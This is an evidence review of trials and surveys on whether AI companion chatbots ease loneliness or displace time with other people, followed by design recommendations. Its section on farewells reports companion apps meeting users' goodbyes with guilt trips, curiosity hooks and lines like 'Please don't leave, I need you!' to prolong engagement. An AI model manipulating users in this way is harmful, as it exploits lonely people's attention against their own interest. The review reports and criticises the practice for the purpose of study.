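Momentary relief can still be worth having. Someone who can't sleep after a funeral may want the next hour to be easier. Marketing professor Erik Hermann, quoted by Schoenberger, called the work "the first rigorous causal evidence" that companions reliably provide momentary relief. That description is fair as long as the claim is limited to momentary relief.

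### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li (2025) had 296 first-semester university students do one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some exchanged messages with a first-year student they didn't know, some exchanged messages with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act as a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on day 15.

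Only the students who had messaged another student were less lonely at the end. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%. Sam did no better than the diary at reducing loneliness, even though students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing an entry. Since Sam did improve these students' mood, it is hard to blame a badly made chatbot or an unsuitable sample for their being no less lonely two weeks later.

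With about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from Sam, perhaps anything under 0.2 or 0.3 SD. But its results make a large benefit unlikely for new students who use this kind of chatbot for two weeks.

The other student helped more even though Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did, so a shortage of kind words can't be the reason. Li's explanation is that people also need to give support. Students were more likely to respond in kind to another student than to Sam, and Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This fits the argument that people learn they matter partly by being useful to someone. But Li's trial didn't vary how much support the students gave. To test the explanation, researchers could have students in some pairs take turns helping each other, and in other pairs have one student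 do all the helping.

There are simpler explanations too. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow first-year student can also become someone to sit with at lunch. The paired students therefore got a living person, a little time in the same place, and a possible way into a social circle, none of which Sam could provide. The trial shows that this combination worked better than a chatbot, but not which parts of it were responsible.

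After the trial, the paired students were the most likely to keep up their routine, followed by the chatbot users and then the diary writers. If the chatbot had met the same need as another student, we would expect people to keep using it about as often, especially since it is always available.

These results are compatible with those of De Freitas's team, who found that a chatbot and a stranger gave similar relief. The stranger was available for only fifteen minutes, while Li's students had two weeks to get acquainted. Much of the value of a new acquaintance probably lies in the relationship that might develop.

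### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to either message Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They measured loneliness four times during the trial with a 20-question scale, and social health with questions such as whether people felt they belonged in their community.

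Over three weeks, using Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. This is weak evidence against both the fear that a companion will damage a user's social life in that time and the hope that it will repair one. The trial was about as small per group as Li's, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that the Replika users who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships with family and friends more. The study found no link between how lonely users were and how humanlike they considered the chatbot.

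"Affected more" here means a larger effect in either direction, helpful or harmful. Participants rated the effect from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful), with 4 as neutral, and the researchers measured the distance from 4, so a user who answered 6 and one who answered 2 had the same score. The researchers also did not randomly assign participants to see Replika as human, so the result may reflect a tendency among some people to give stronger answers to every question about a chatbot.

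### Why heavy users look lonelier

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant to a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Within each version, some people discussed personal matters, some impersonal ones, and some whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

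According to the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes, which included loneliness and time spent socialising. The first version suggested that voice might ease loneliness compared with text, and news reports repeated this, but the revised analysis doesn't support it. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

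Its best-known finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how much extra time people spent on it.

Lonely people may use a chatbot more because they have little to do in the evenings, and adjusting for loneliness at the start of a study wouldn't fully account for this. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week becomes lonelier and also has more reason to talk to ChatGPT.

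Heavy use may well make people lonelier too. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use, for example by limiting some to ten minutes a day.

### A month of personal conversations

The largest trial is also the least favourable to AI. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a randomly chosen half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

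People assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, although they found the conversations pleasant. They also ate more dinners alone and, Osmonbekov reports, saw friends and family less.

In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the economists had given reasons to expect either result. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and get useful feedback. They might also encourage people to dwell on their problems or feel they were right in every quarrel. Because the team committed to its main outcomes in advance, it couldn't pick the most negative of many results afterwards.

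However, a harm can be statistically significant in a trial this big and still be very small. The economists planned for 8,000 people to finish, which would have let them detect an effect of 0.06 SD, less than a third of a small effect by Cohen's rule of thumb. On a loneliness question scored from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2.5 points, that would be 0.15 points. One user would never notice an effect of this size, but it would matter to a health ministry if it affected millions of people.

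It is also unclear whether the AI caused the harm. The control group had no task, so the groups differed in how much time they spent thinking about their troubles as well as in whether they talked to AI. Writing about a grievance every day for a month might lower someone's spirits just as much. Li's trial included a diary group and found the chatbot no worse, but the diary group wrote only one sentence a day, which left little room for brooding. With 296 people, the trial also couldn't have detected an effect as small as the French trial could.

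Participants reported how many days they had talked to an AI, and the researchers never saw the conversations. If many people skipped days, the harm to those who followed the instructions would be larger than the average effect. The trial also measured the effect of asking people to talk to AI about their lives. Many of them would never have chosen to do so, and keen Replika users might respond quite differently.

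Nicholas Epley, the behavioural scientist quoted earlier on remote work, told Osmonbekov that people don't get a sense of "being known by another person" from a chatbot. He may be right, but the French trial can't test this because it had no group that talked to people instead. Participants could also use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Le Chat, so the trial doesn't show that AI companions in particular do harm. But its result is consistent with that of *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial in which people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely.

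### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | AI used | Compared with | Length | People | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3 companion | Stranger, YouTube or nothing | 15 minutes | 227 analysed | Fell by 0.25 SD straight after the chat |
| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | GPT-4 companion | Two unemotional chatbots | 15 minutes | 1,381 | About 0.2 to 0.3 SD lower than with the others straight after |
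| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | GPT-4 companion with memory | Answering questions | 7 days | 676 completed | Fell by 0.20 SD straight after each chat |
| Li | Custom supportive chatbot | Another student or a diary | 14 days | 296 | No better than the diary; fell by about 9% with another student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 21 days | 183 | No significant effect |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | Other voices and topics | 28 days | 981 | No significant difference between versions |
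| Fréget and colleagues | Tool of the user's choice | Usual behaviour | 28 days | 12,365 | Rose |

Treatments usually look more effective when the comparator is weak, as with the waiting lists in the therapy trials. This explains some of the results here. A companion looks much better when compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing than with YouTube, and worse when compared with another student than with a diary. But the choice of comparator can't explain all the results, because the French trial compared AI with no particular activity and got the worst result of all.

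The timing of the measurement explains more. Researchers find benefits when they measure loneliness within minutes of a conversation, but not when they measure it after two weeks or more. The trials differ in many other ways, so this pattern would be weak evidence by itself, but it also appears within two of the trials, which makes it more convincing. De Freitas's participants felt better after each conversation but started the next one about as lonely as the controls. Li's students were in better spirits after talking to Sam but were no less lonely on day 15.

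The trials that found no lasting effect may be compatible with the French trial, which found harm. Li's trial and the Replika trial were smaller, and each has an uncertainty of at least 0.2 SD in either direction. If the French effect was close to the smallest that trial could detect, neither smaller trial would have had much chance of detecting it.

The effects of longer use are harder to judge. People who use companions for years may come to rely on them in ways that a four-week trial can't capture. The evidence beyond a month comes mainly from surveys such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users for about a year but didn't assign anyone to use it.

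### Who was left out

These trials include few people like the widow who can't leave her flat, whom defenders of AI companions often have in mind. De Freitas's and Guingrich's teams recruited adults online, with average ages of about 40 and 34. More than 60% of the people in the Replika trial were married, living with a partner or dating. Li chose first-year students because moving to university puts them at risk of loneliness, but a campus is full of people to meet. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on that study, told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

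Most of the participants also weren't very lonely, so there was little loneliness for a chatbot to reduce. De Freitas's participants averaged about 36 on a 100-point loneliness scale, and the median score in the French team's pilot was about 5 on a scale from 3 to 9.

The French economists planned to compare lonelier people with less lonely ones, and to compare age groups. These comparisons could be very informative about lonely adults in general, but the oldest age group is 55 and over, which puts a 56-year-old office worker together with a housebound 85-year-old. An online panel also reaches few people who struggle to use a smartphone.

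For isolated older people, the evidence is encouraging but much weaker. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. That decline is hard to interpret by itself, because in De Freitas's week-long trial loneliness also fell among the controls, who only answered questions about it. The talking robot tested in Tokyo did reduce loneliness, but human operators wrote its replies.

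We therefore can't judge whether companions would help a housebound widow from their failure to help students. Momentary relief may also matter more to someone whose evenings are all alike. A useful trial would randomly assign housebound people to a companion, regular phone calls like those in the Texas trial, or their usual routine for at least six months. The researchers should ask about loneliness at random times of day, not just after a chat, because a questionnaire given as the conversation ends will mostly measure the momentary relief.

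### Would newer models do better?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are far behind current commercial models, so these results may already be out of date. But a rough comparison of De Freitas's experiments suggests that the large advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 evidently didn't increase momentary relief much. Fifteen minutes with the GPT-3 companion in 2023 lowered loneliness by 6.8 points, and fifteen minutes with the GPT-4 companion in 2024 lowered it by 8.7. The two experiments recruited different people and gave the chatbot different instructions, so even this small improvement may not be due to the model.

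The French trial used much more recent systems. According to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), it ran from late January to the end of February 2026, and people could choose their own tool. Its results count against the idea that earlier trials found no lasting benefit only because their chatbots were primitive. They don't show that newer models are worse for people, since no group in the trial used an older one. Models have improved again since February, and none of these trials tested the latest ones.

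Whether improving AI companions further will help depends on what was missing. Better memory, or a companion that starts conversations, could make people feel better known, and both are engineering problems. If Li is right that people also need to be useful to someone, a more eloquent chatbot won't make much difference. And if her students became less lonely because they had met someone they might see again on campus, better replies from the chatbot won't help either.

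## Do AI companions reduce time spent with other people?

An hour with an AI companion replaces an hour of something else. If the user would have spent it watching television, nobody loses any company, but if the user would have had supper with a sister, they lose each other's company. The displacement hypothesis holds that some of the time and attention people give a new technology would otherwise have gone to other people.

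AI companions can reduce time spent with other people even if they are used only briefly. In the French trial, daily AI conversations led to more dinners alone. Louis Fréget, one of the trial's economists, told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might prolong brooding and leave someone "slightly less inclined to go out".

### What happened with the early internet

The hypothesis became prominent through research on the early internet. In 1995 and 1996, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 of these households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles, and become lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people mostly used the internet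 to communicate.

Within a few years the pattern had largely disappeared. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues describe a further survey of 208 members of the original families. Heavier internet use was associated with rising loneliness at first, but not in the later period. The team also followed several hundred Pittsburgh residents who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, people who used the internet more saw slightly more of their friends and family face to face. As households went online, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television.

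*Internet Paradox Revisited* found that heavier internet use was associated with less loneliness among extroverts and more among introverts, which it calls a "rich get richer" pattern.

One likely reason for the change is that few of the original families' friends and relatives were online in 1995, so time on the internet was mostly time away from people they knew. A few years later, they could email those same people. But a user of an AI companion doesn't hear from her friends any more often when they install companions too. The internet's history shows that first-year findings may not last, but it gives little reason to expect any harm from companions to fade in the same way.

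Kraut's team hoped to settle the question with a randomised experiment. They offered free internet service to half of the households that had bought computers and $225 to the rest. Within six months, 84% of the households offered money had arranged their own internet access, compared with 94% of those offered free service, so the two groups barely differed in access. Researchers comparing AI users with non-users increasingly face the same problem.

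### Do lonely people turn to AI, or does AI make people lonely?

Lonely people may also turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a German survey of nearly 3,300 adults. Those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life or current events tended to be lonelier and more withdrawn than those who didn't, especially among men and young people. We would expect this result whether AI makes people lonely or lonely people seek out AI.

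Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much people used them did not directly predict loneliness, but the size of their social network and their neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low) did. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one survey.

Researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly to test whether loneliness predicts more chatbot use later, and whether chatbot use predicts more loneliness later. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) did this over a year with more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia.

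Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a study that surveyed people four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

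The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

Both measures support the view that lonely people turn to AI, but only the single question supports the view that AI then makes them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the measures differ because social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, which four months of chatting would hardly change. The difference could also be due to chance, and she and Folk call their analysis exploratory.

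They also asked about events such as moving house or breaking up with a partner. A break-up could raise both loneliness and chatbot use. People felt less connected four months after a break-up, but they did not use chatbots more. Break-ups therefore probably don't explain the results, though smaller troubles, such as a quarrel with a friend, might.

Feeling more isolated isn't the same as seeing fewer people, so to test displacement, researchers have to measure contact itself.

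### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* is the longest study of companion users that measures time spent with other people. The researchers, including Kraut, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. In both surveys, the researchers asked how intensively people used their chatbots, how much they used them for company, and how freely they confided in them. In the second, they also asked how much time per day people had spent with others in person during the past week, with six possible answers from less than 10 minutes to more than 3 hours.

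The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing passes through time spent with other people. At the second survey, someone whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive than average spent 0.17 SD less time with others. Each additional SD of time with others was associated with 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Spending 0.17 SD less time with others therefore predicts wellbeing about 0.02 SD lower (0.17 × 0.14).

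| Measure of chatbot use | Link to time with people | Link from time with people to wellbeing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 SD |
| Use for company | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 SD |
| Confiding | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 SD |

For intensity, the interval runs from −0.05 to −0.01, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is tiny. A fall of 0.02 SD, roughly 0.03 points on the researchers' 7-point scale, would move the average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th.

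The researchers' estimates suggest that less time with people explained only about a quarter of the link between intensity of chatbot use and lower wellbeing, although they write that it "mainly" explained the link. Accounting for time with people changed the estimate from −0.08 to −0.06, and the remaining link was no longer statistically significant.

#### Who answered the second survey

About 63% of the original participants did not answer the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and could not be contacted. Roughly nine in ten of the original participants still on Prolific did answer, which suggests that few refused.

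Participants who returned had been less happy at the start, and had used Character.AI less intensively, than those who didn't. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but could adjust only for differences they had measured. Someone who left Prolific because a new job took up her time might also have stopped using Character.AI and begun seeing more people, and the study would have missed her.

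#### Which came first?

A more serious problem is that current chatbot use, time with people and current wellbeing all come from the second survey. Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody. She sees fewer people, feels worse, and then starts spending her evenings on Character.AI. Her answers would fit the displacement pattern even though the chatbot wasn't the reason she saw fewer people. With enough people like her in the sample, multiplying the two links would give the same −0.02.

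Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier doesn't account for unhappiness that began after that. The first survey also didn't ask about time with people, so the results can't show that anyone's contact fell. Someone who has always seen few people would give the same answer in the later survey as someone who recently stopped seeing friends.

The researchers also simulated chatbot use between the two surveys by blending the answers from both. The link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing remained, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answers. This could mean that people use chatbots more while they are unhappy, or that chatbots do harm that soon fades.

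Some of the findings suggest that companionship can develop gradually. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described theirs in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots most intensively at the start also used them more for company a year later, even after adjustment for how much they had done so before. Trials of a few weeks could miss a gradual change like this, so the study is worth repeating with more frequent surveys.

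### Do companions make up for having few friends?

An earlier study by the same group, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users to test whether companions help people who have few others to rely on. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the platform, although 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with smaller social networks were only slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason, by about 3 percentage points for a network 1 SD smaller.

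Chatbot users who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower on a 7-point wellbeing scale than other users, after adjustment for how intensively they used the chatbots. Unhappy people may well seek out companionship, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbots made them unhappy.

Among all users, people with larger networks had higher wellbeing, by about half a point per standard deviation of network size. This link was about as strong among people who used chatbots for companionship, though it should have been weaker if companions made up for missing friends. Even at the most favourable end of the interval, companionship from a chatbot would have offset less than a third of the disadvantage of a small network. This is fairly good evidence that these users had not found a full substitute for friends. It doesn't rule out partial help, and the companionship group had only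 about 130 people.

The findings on overall use are more favourable to chatbots. Users who were more intensively involved with chatbots, for any purpose, had higher wellbeing, and the link was stronger among people with small social networks. Each additional standard deviation (SD) of intensity was associated with 0.36 points higher wellbeing among users whose networks were 1 SD below average size, and 0.14 points among those whose networks were 1 SD above.

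Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit people get from their friends, but the same figures are also consistent with chatbots helping most when people have few friends. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. Zhang and colleagues' estimates for overall use show nearly the reverse.

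We should be cautious about both versions because the intensity score included whether people were proud to tell others they used chatbots. Contented people may be more likely to say yes to such questions.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Since many people already use AI, researchers can study its effects by paying some of them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* describes such a trial with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. The researchers, again including Kraut, randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services and checked whether participants were still sending messages to ChatGPT.

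Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 SD), saw others in person more often (by 0.18 SD), and felt better supported. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

Because the researchers assigned people to stop, this study is better evidence of cause and effect than the Character.AI surveys. But it is mostly about uses of AI other than companionship. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and one in five had never used AI socially. Only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

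These people seem to have regained a reason to ask others for help. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of consulting ChatGPT. Asking a relative how long to roast a chicken can easily lead to twenty minutes of family news. People who take every small question to an AI may lose these conversations, just as remote workers lost chance conversations when they left the office.

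This explanation is plausible, but few participants volunteered it. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned going to people instead of AI for help or conversation. Another 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. About 42% reported little or no change.

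The time people spent using AI probably doesn't explain the effect by itself. If AI had been taking up hours that people would have spent with friends, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most from stopping, but they gained no more than lighter users. People who had had their accounts longer did gain more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

Several features of the trial could have exaggerated the benefit. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and those who expected a digital detox to help may have reported more benefit as a result. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. This may partly explain why only 14% of the two-week group did not complete the final survey of the trial period, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The researchers got similar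 estimates when they adjusted for this difference.

However, the effect of stopping completely may be larger, because about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain. Two weeks after the trial ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely. Participants could use AI again by then, so they may have kept up some of the contact they had made. But about three in ten of the original 625 were missing at that point.

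We can't infer from these results what would happen if devoted Replika users stopped using it. They would lose something they experience as a relationship, and many might grieve before contacting a friend. The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

### When AI leads people to one another

AI can also increase contact between people. Dunn and her colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.

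This study is a useful counterexample to displacement, because both groups talked to an AI and only the purpose differed. It doesn't show that AI is better than rehearsing with a friend or in front of a mirror. It also concerns a single conversation, and one awkward talk with a landlord is quite different from making a friend.

Evidence that companions make people more sociable in general is weaker. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who were given nothing. But feeling more connected doesn't necessarily mean seeing more people, and being given nothing is a weak comparison. He also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. We don't know whether the practice worked. A companion that never takes offence may help users practise starting a conversation,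 but it may not help them learn when they are talking too much.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which companions that imitate emotional intelligence appeared to improve users' mental health but harm their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when people used augmented reality, which places the companion's image in their surroundings, than when they used text alone. If that is right, asking users only how they feel will make companions look better than they are, because it leaves out the harm to the people around them.

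### How strong is the case for displacement?

The best evidence comes from the two randomised trials. Fréget and colleagues got people in France to talk to AI more, and they spent more time alone. In the American trial, participants saw more of other people after researchers got them to use AI less. A flaw in either trial could explain its result, but the possible flaws differ, so it would be something of a coincidence if both trials were wrong in the same direction. AI use therefore probably displaces some contact with other people, at least over a few weeks.

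Neither trial tested people who had chosen a companion app for themselves. The Character.AI panel followed such people, and its results fit displacement, but they would look much the same if lonely or unhappy people were turning to chatbots. Folk and Dunn found more consistent support for that direction than for the reverse. Both could be true, in a cycle where lonely people turn to AI, then spend less time with others and become lonelier. No study has yet measured each step of this cycle in order.

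A small average effect could also hide large differences between users. If 19 people in 20 see their friends as often as before and the twentieth stops seeing hers, the average will fall only slightly. The harm should fall mainly on people who already spend time with others, although someone who eats every dinner alone might become less likely to accept an invitation.

Researchers could test this by paying regular users of companion apps to stop for a month, as the ChatGPT trial did, and assigning others to carry on. They would need to record shared meals, visits and calls before and during the month. If the main problem is that companions take time away from friends, users with many friends should see more of them after stopping. If the companion had been making up for a lack of company, users with few friends should mostly feel lonelier.

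## How should AI companions be designed in light of this evidence?

An AI companion can make someone feel less lonely for an evening, but no trial has shown that it leaves people less lonely a month later, and using AI probably takes some time away from other people. A good design would keep the short-term relief while reducing users' time with other people as little as possible. Researchers have tested very few ways of doing this, and the best evidence is about a small detail, how an app replies when its user wants to leave.

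### When the user says goodbye

Unlike most software users, people who use AI companions sometimes say goodbye before leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. When a user says goodbye, the company is about to lose that user's attention.

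To find out how apps respond when a user leaves, the researchers had an OpenAI model pose as a user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. Manipulative replies, such as guilt trips and hints of something left unsaid, made up 59% of replies to the goodbye from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across those five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

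This count is a little strict, because about a third of the manipulative replies contained a line like "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say to a guest. Even if we drop those replies, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still count as manipulative.

The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 adults. Each chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, received one of six replies, and could stay for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 only read one of the exchanges (the plain goodbye was slightly different) and rated their intention to quit such an app from 0 to 100.

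| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

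According to the paper's summary, such replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure apparently refers to the number of messages, which started close to zero. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. People didn't stay for enjoyment. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply did not change how much people expected to enjoy chatting further, which was about 57 out of 100.

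The obvious design is therefore a plain goodbye, which the experiment already tested. Some users might find it cold, but a companion could still say that it was a good conversation without asking the user to stay. A bigger uncertainty is how appeals to stay affect people after a year with the same companion. Guilt had no detectable effect on people new to the chatbot, but it might well affect someone who thinks of it as a partner.

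### What counts as success

A company that judges its companion by minutes of use would count the curiosity hook as an improvement. It could instead measure how lonely users generally feel and how often they see or speak to other people. It would survey a random sample of users at random times of day, not just after a chat, and include people who had stopped using the app.

The company could then give a new version to a random half of the sample and compare the halves after three months. About 1,600 people in each half, a small sample for an app with millions of users, would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD.

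No companion company appears to have published such a comparison. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models, and The Decoder reports that the share of ChatGPT's replies that followed the company's rules on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%. That is a real improvement, but these tests assess only the replies, so a model could pass all of them while its users saw their friends less and less.

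Human contact is an imperfect target too. If a woman spends fewer evenings with a bullying partner, that would count as a loss of contact, so the company should measure loneliness as well. Privacy is a harder problem, because a firm that knows which users are loneliest also knows whom it could most easily sell to. It would be safer for outside researchers to hold the users' answers.

### Encouraging contact with particular people

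In Li's trial, messaging a fellow student reduced loneliness and messaging a chatbot didn't. This is a reason to design companions that help users contact other people. General advice to "see friends" is probably too vague to help much, but a companion that remembers past conversations could make specific suggestions. If a user finds Sundays hard and has mentioned that his sister does too, it could suggest calling her, help him decide what to say first, and ask the next day how it went. If he wants his mother's soup recipe, it could suggest asking her for it.

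An AI companion could also help someone join a local group, for example by finding a lunch club that meets on Tuesdays and explaining what happens when a newcomer walks in. It would need accurate information, because an anxious person who arrives at a locked hall may not try again.

The closest test is Dunn's experiment, in which an AI helped people prepare for a single difficult conversation. Nobody has shown that months of such suggestions lead to more friendships. Researchers could randomly assign users to suggestions about named people, general advice or neither, and compare how often each group met other people.

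Suggestions to contact other people could easily backfire. Someone who complains to a companion about an exhausting sister may feel brushed off when it tells her to call her sister. The companion also has only the user's account, and could send her back to a relative who mistreats her. It should therefore ask whom the user would like to see more of, and stop mentioning anyone she rules out.

### Limits and breaks for heavy users

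The argument for limiting use rests on the finding that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. An app could suggest a break after an hour, let users set a stopping time, or cut them off after a fixed time. There seems to be no published trial of any of these in a companion app.

Some evidence also counts against fixed limits, since the heaviest daily users gained no more than lighter users from giving up ChatGPT for two weeks. A limit could do the most harm to people with nobody else to talk to, for example by ending a conversation at two in the morning.

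A stopping time that users choose is easier to defend than one chosen for them, because someone who decides at noon to stop at 11 p.m. does so before the conversation becomes hard to leave. But the people who most need a stopping time may never set one. Companies could fairly cheaply test whether the setting helps by randomly offering it to some heavy users and measuring their sleep, loneliness and contact with other people.

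### Honesty about being an AI

*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that designing software to have warmth and personality encourages people to treat it as a social being, which may be risky for vulnerable users. A companion should at least say that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks. Users may still benefit, since people in the loneliness experiments felt better after talking to a companion they knew was an AI.

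A label probably does little to prevent attachment, though. Even very attached users mostly doubt that their companion has feelings, so a label gives them no new information. Participants in the goodbye experiment also knew they were talking to an AI, yet the message "I need you" still delayed their leaving.

It may therefore matter more that companions don't claim to have needs. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to be warm without having a backstory or a fear of death. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one of two equally friendly companions, only one of which says it gets lonely, and following the participants for several months.

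Role play complicates the rule because an adult writing a romance with a vampire doesn't want the vampire to keep mentioning that it is software. A reasonable exception would let the character express invented needs in a story the user has set up, but not when the user is trying to leave or seems to be mistaking the fiction for reality.

### Changing or withdrawing a companion

A company can hurt users by changing even a well-designed companion. In a study described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. When Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI introduced the less flattering GPT-5 in 2025, the share in ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33%.

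OpenAI had announced its change in advance and Replika hadn't, but we can't attribute the smaller rise after OpenAI's change to the warning, because Replika's users were also more likely to want an intimate relationship. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", but he worries that it leaves users vulnerable to the company's decisions.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares many more cases. The researchers collected 30 changes on 19 platforms, from new message limits to complete shutdowns, and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of those changes. They used software to detect signs of distress and unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends.

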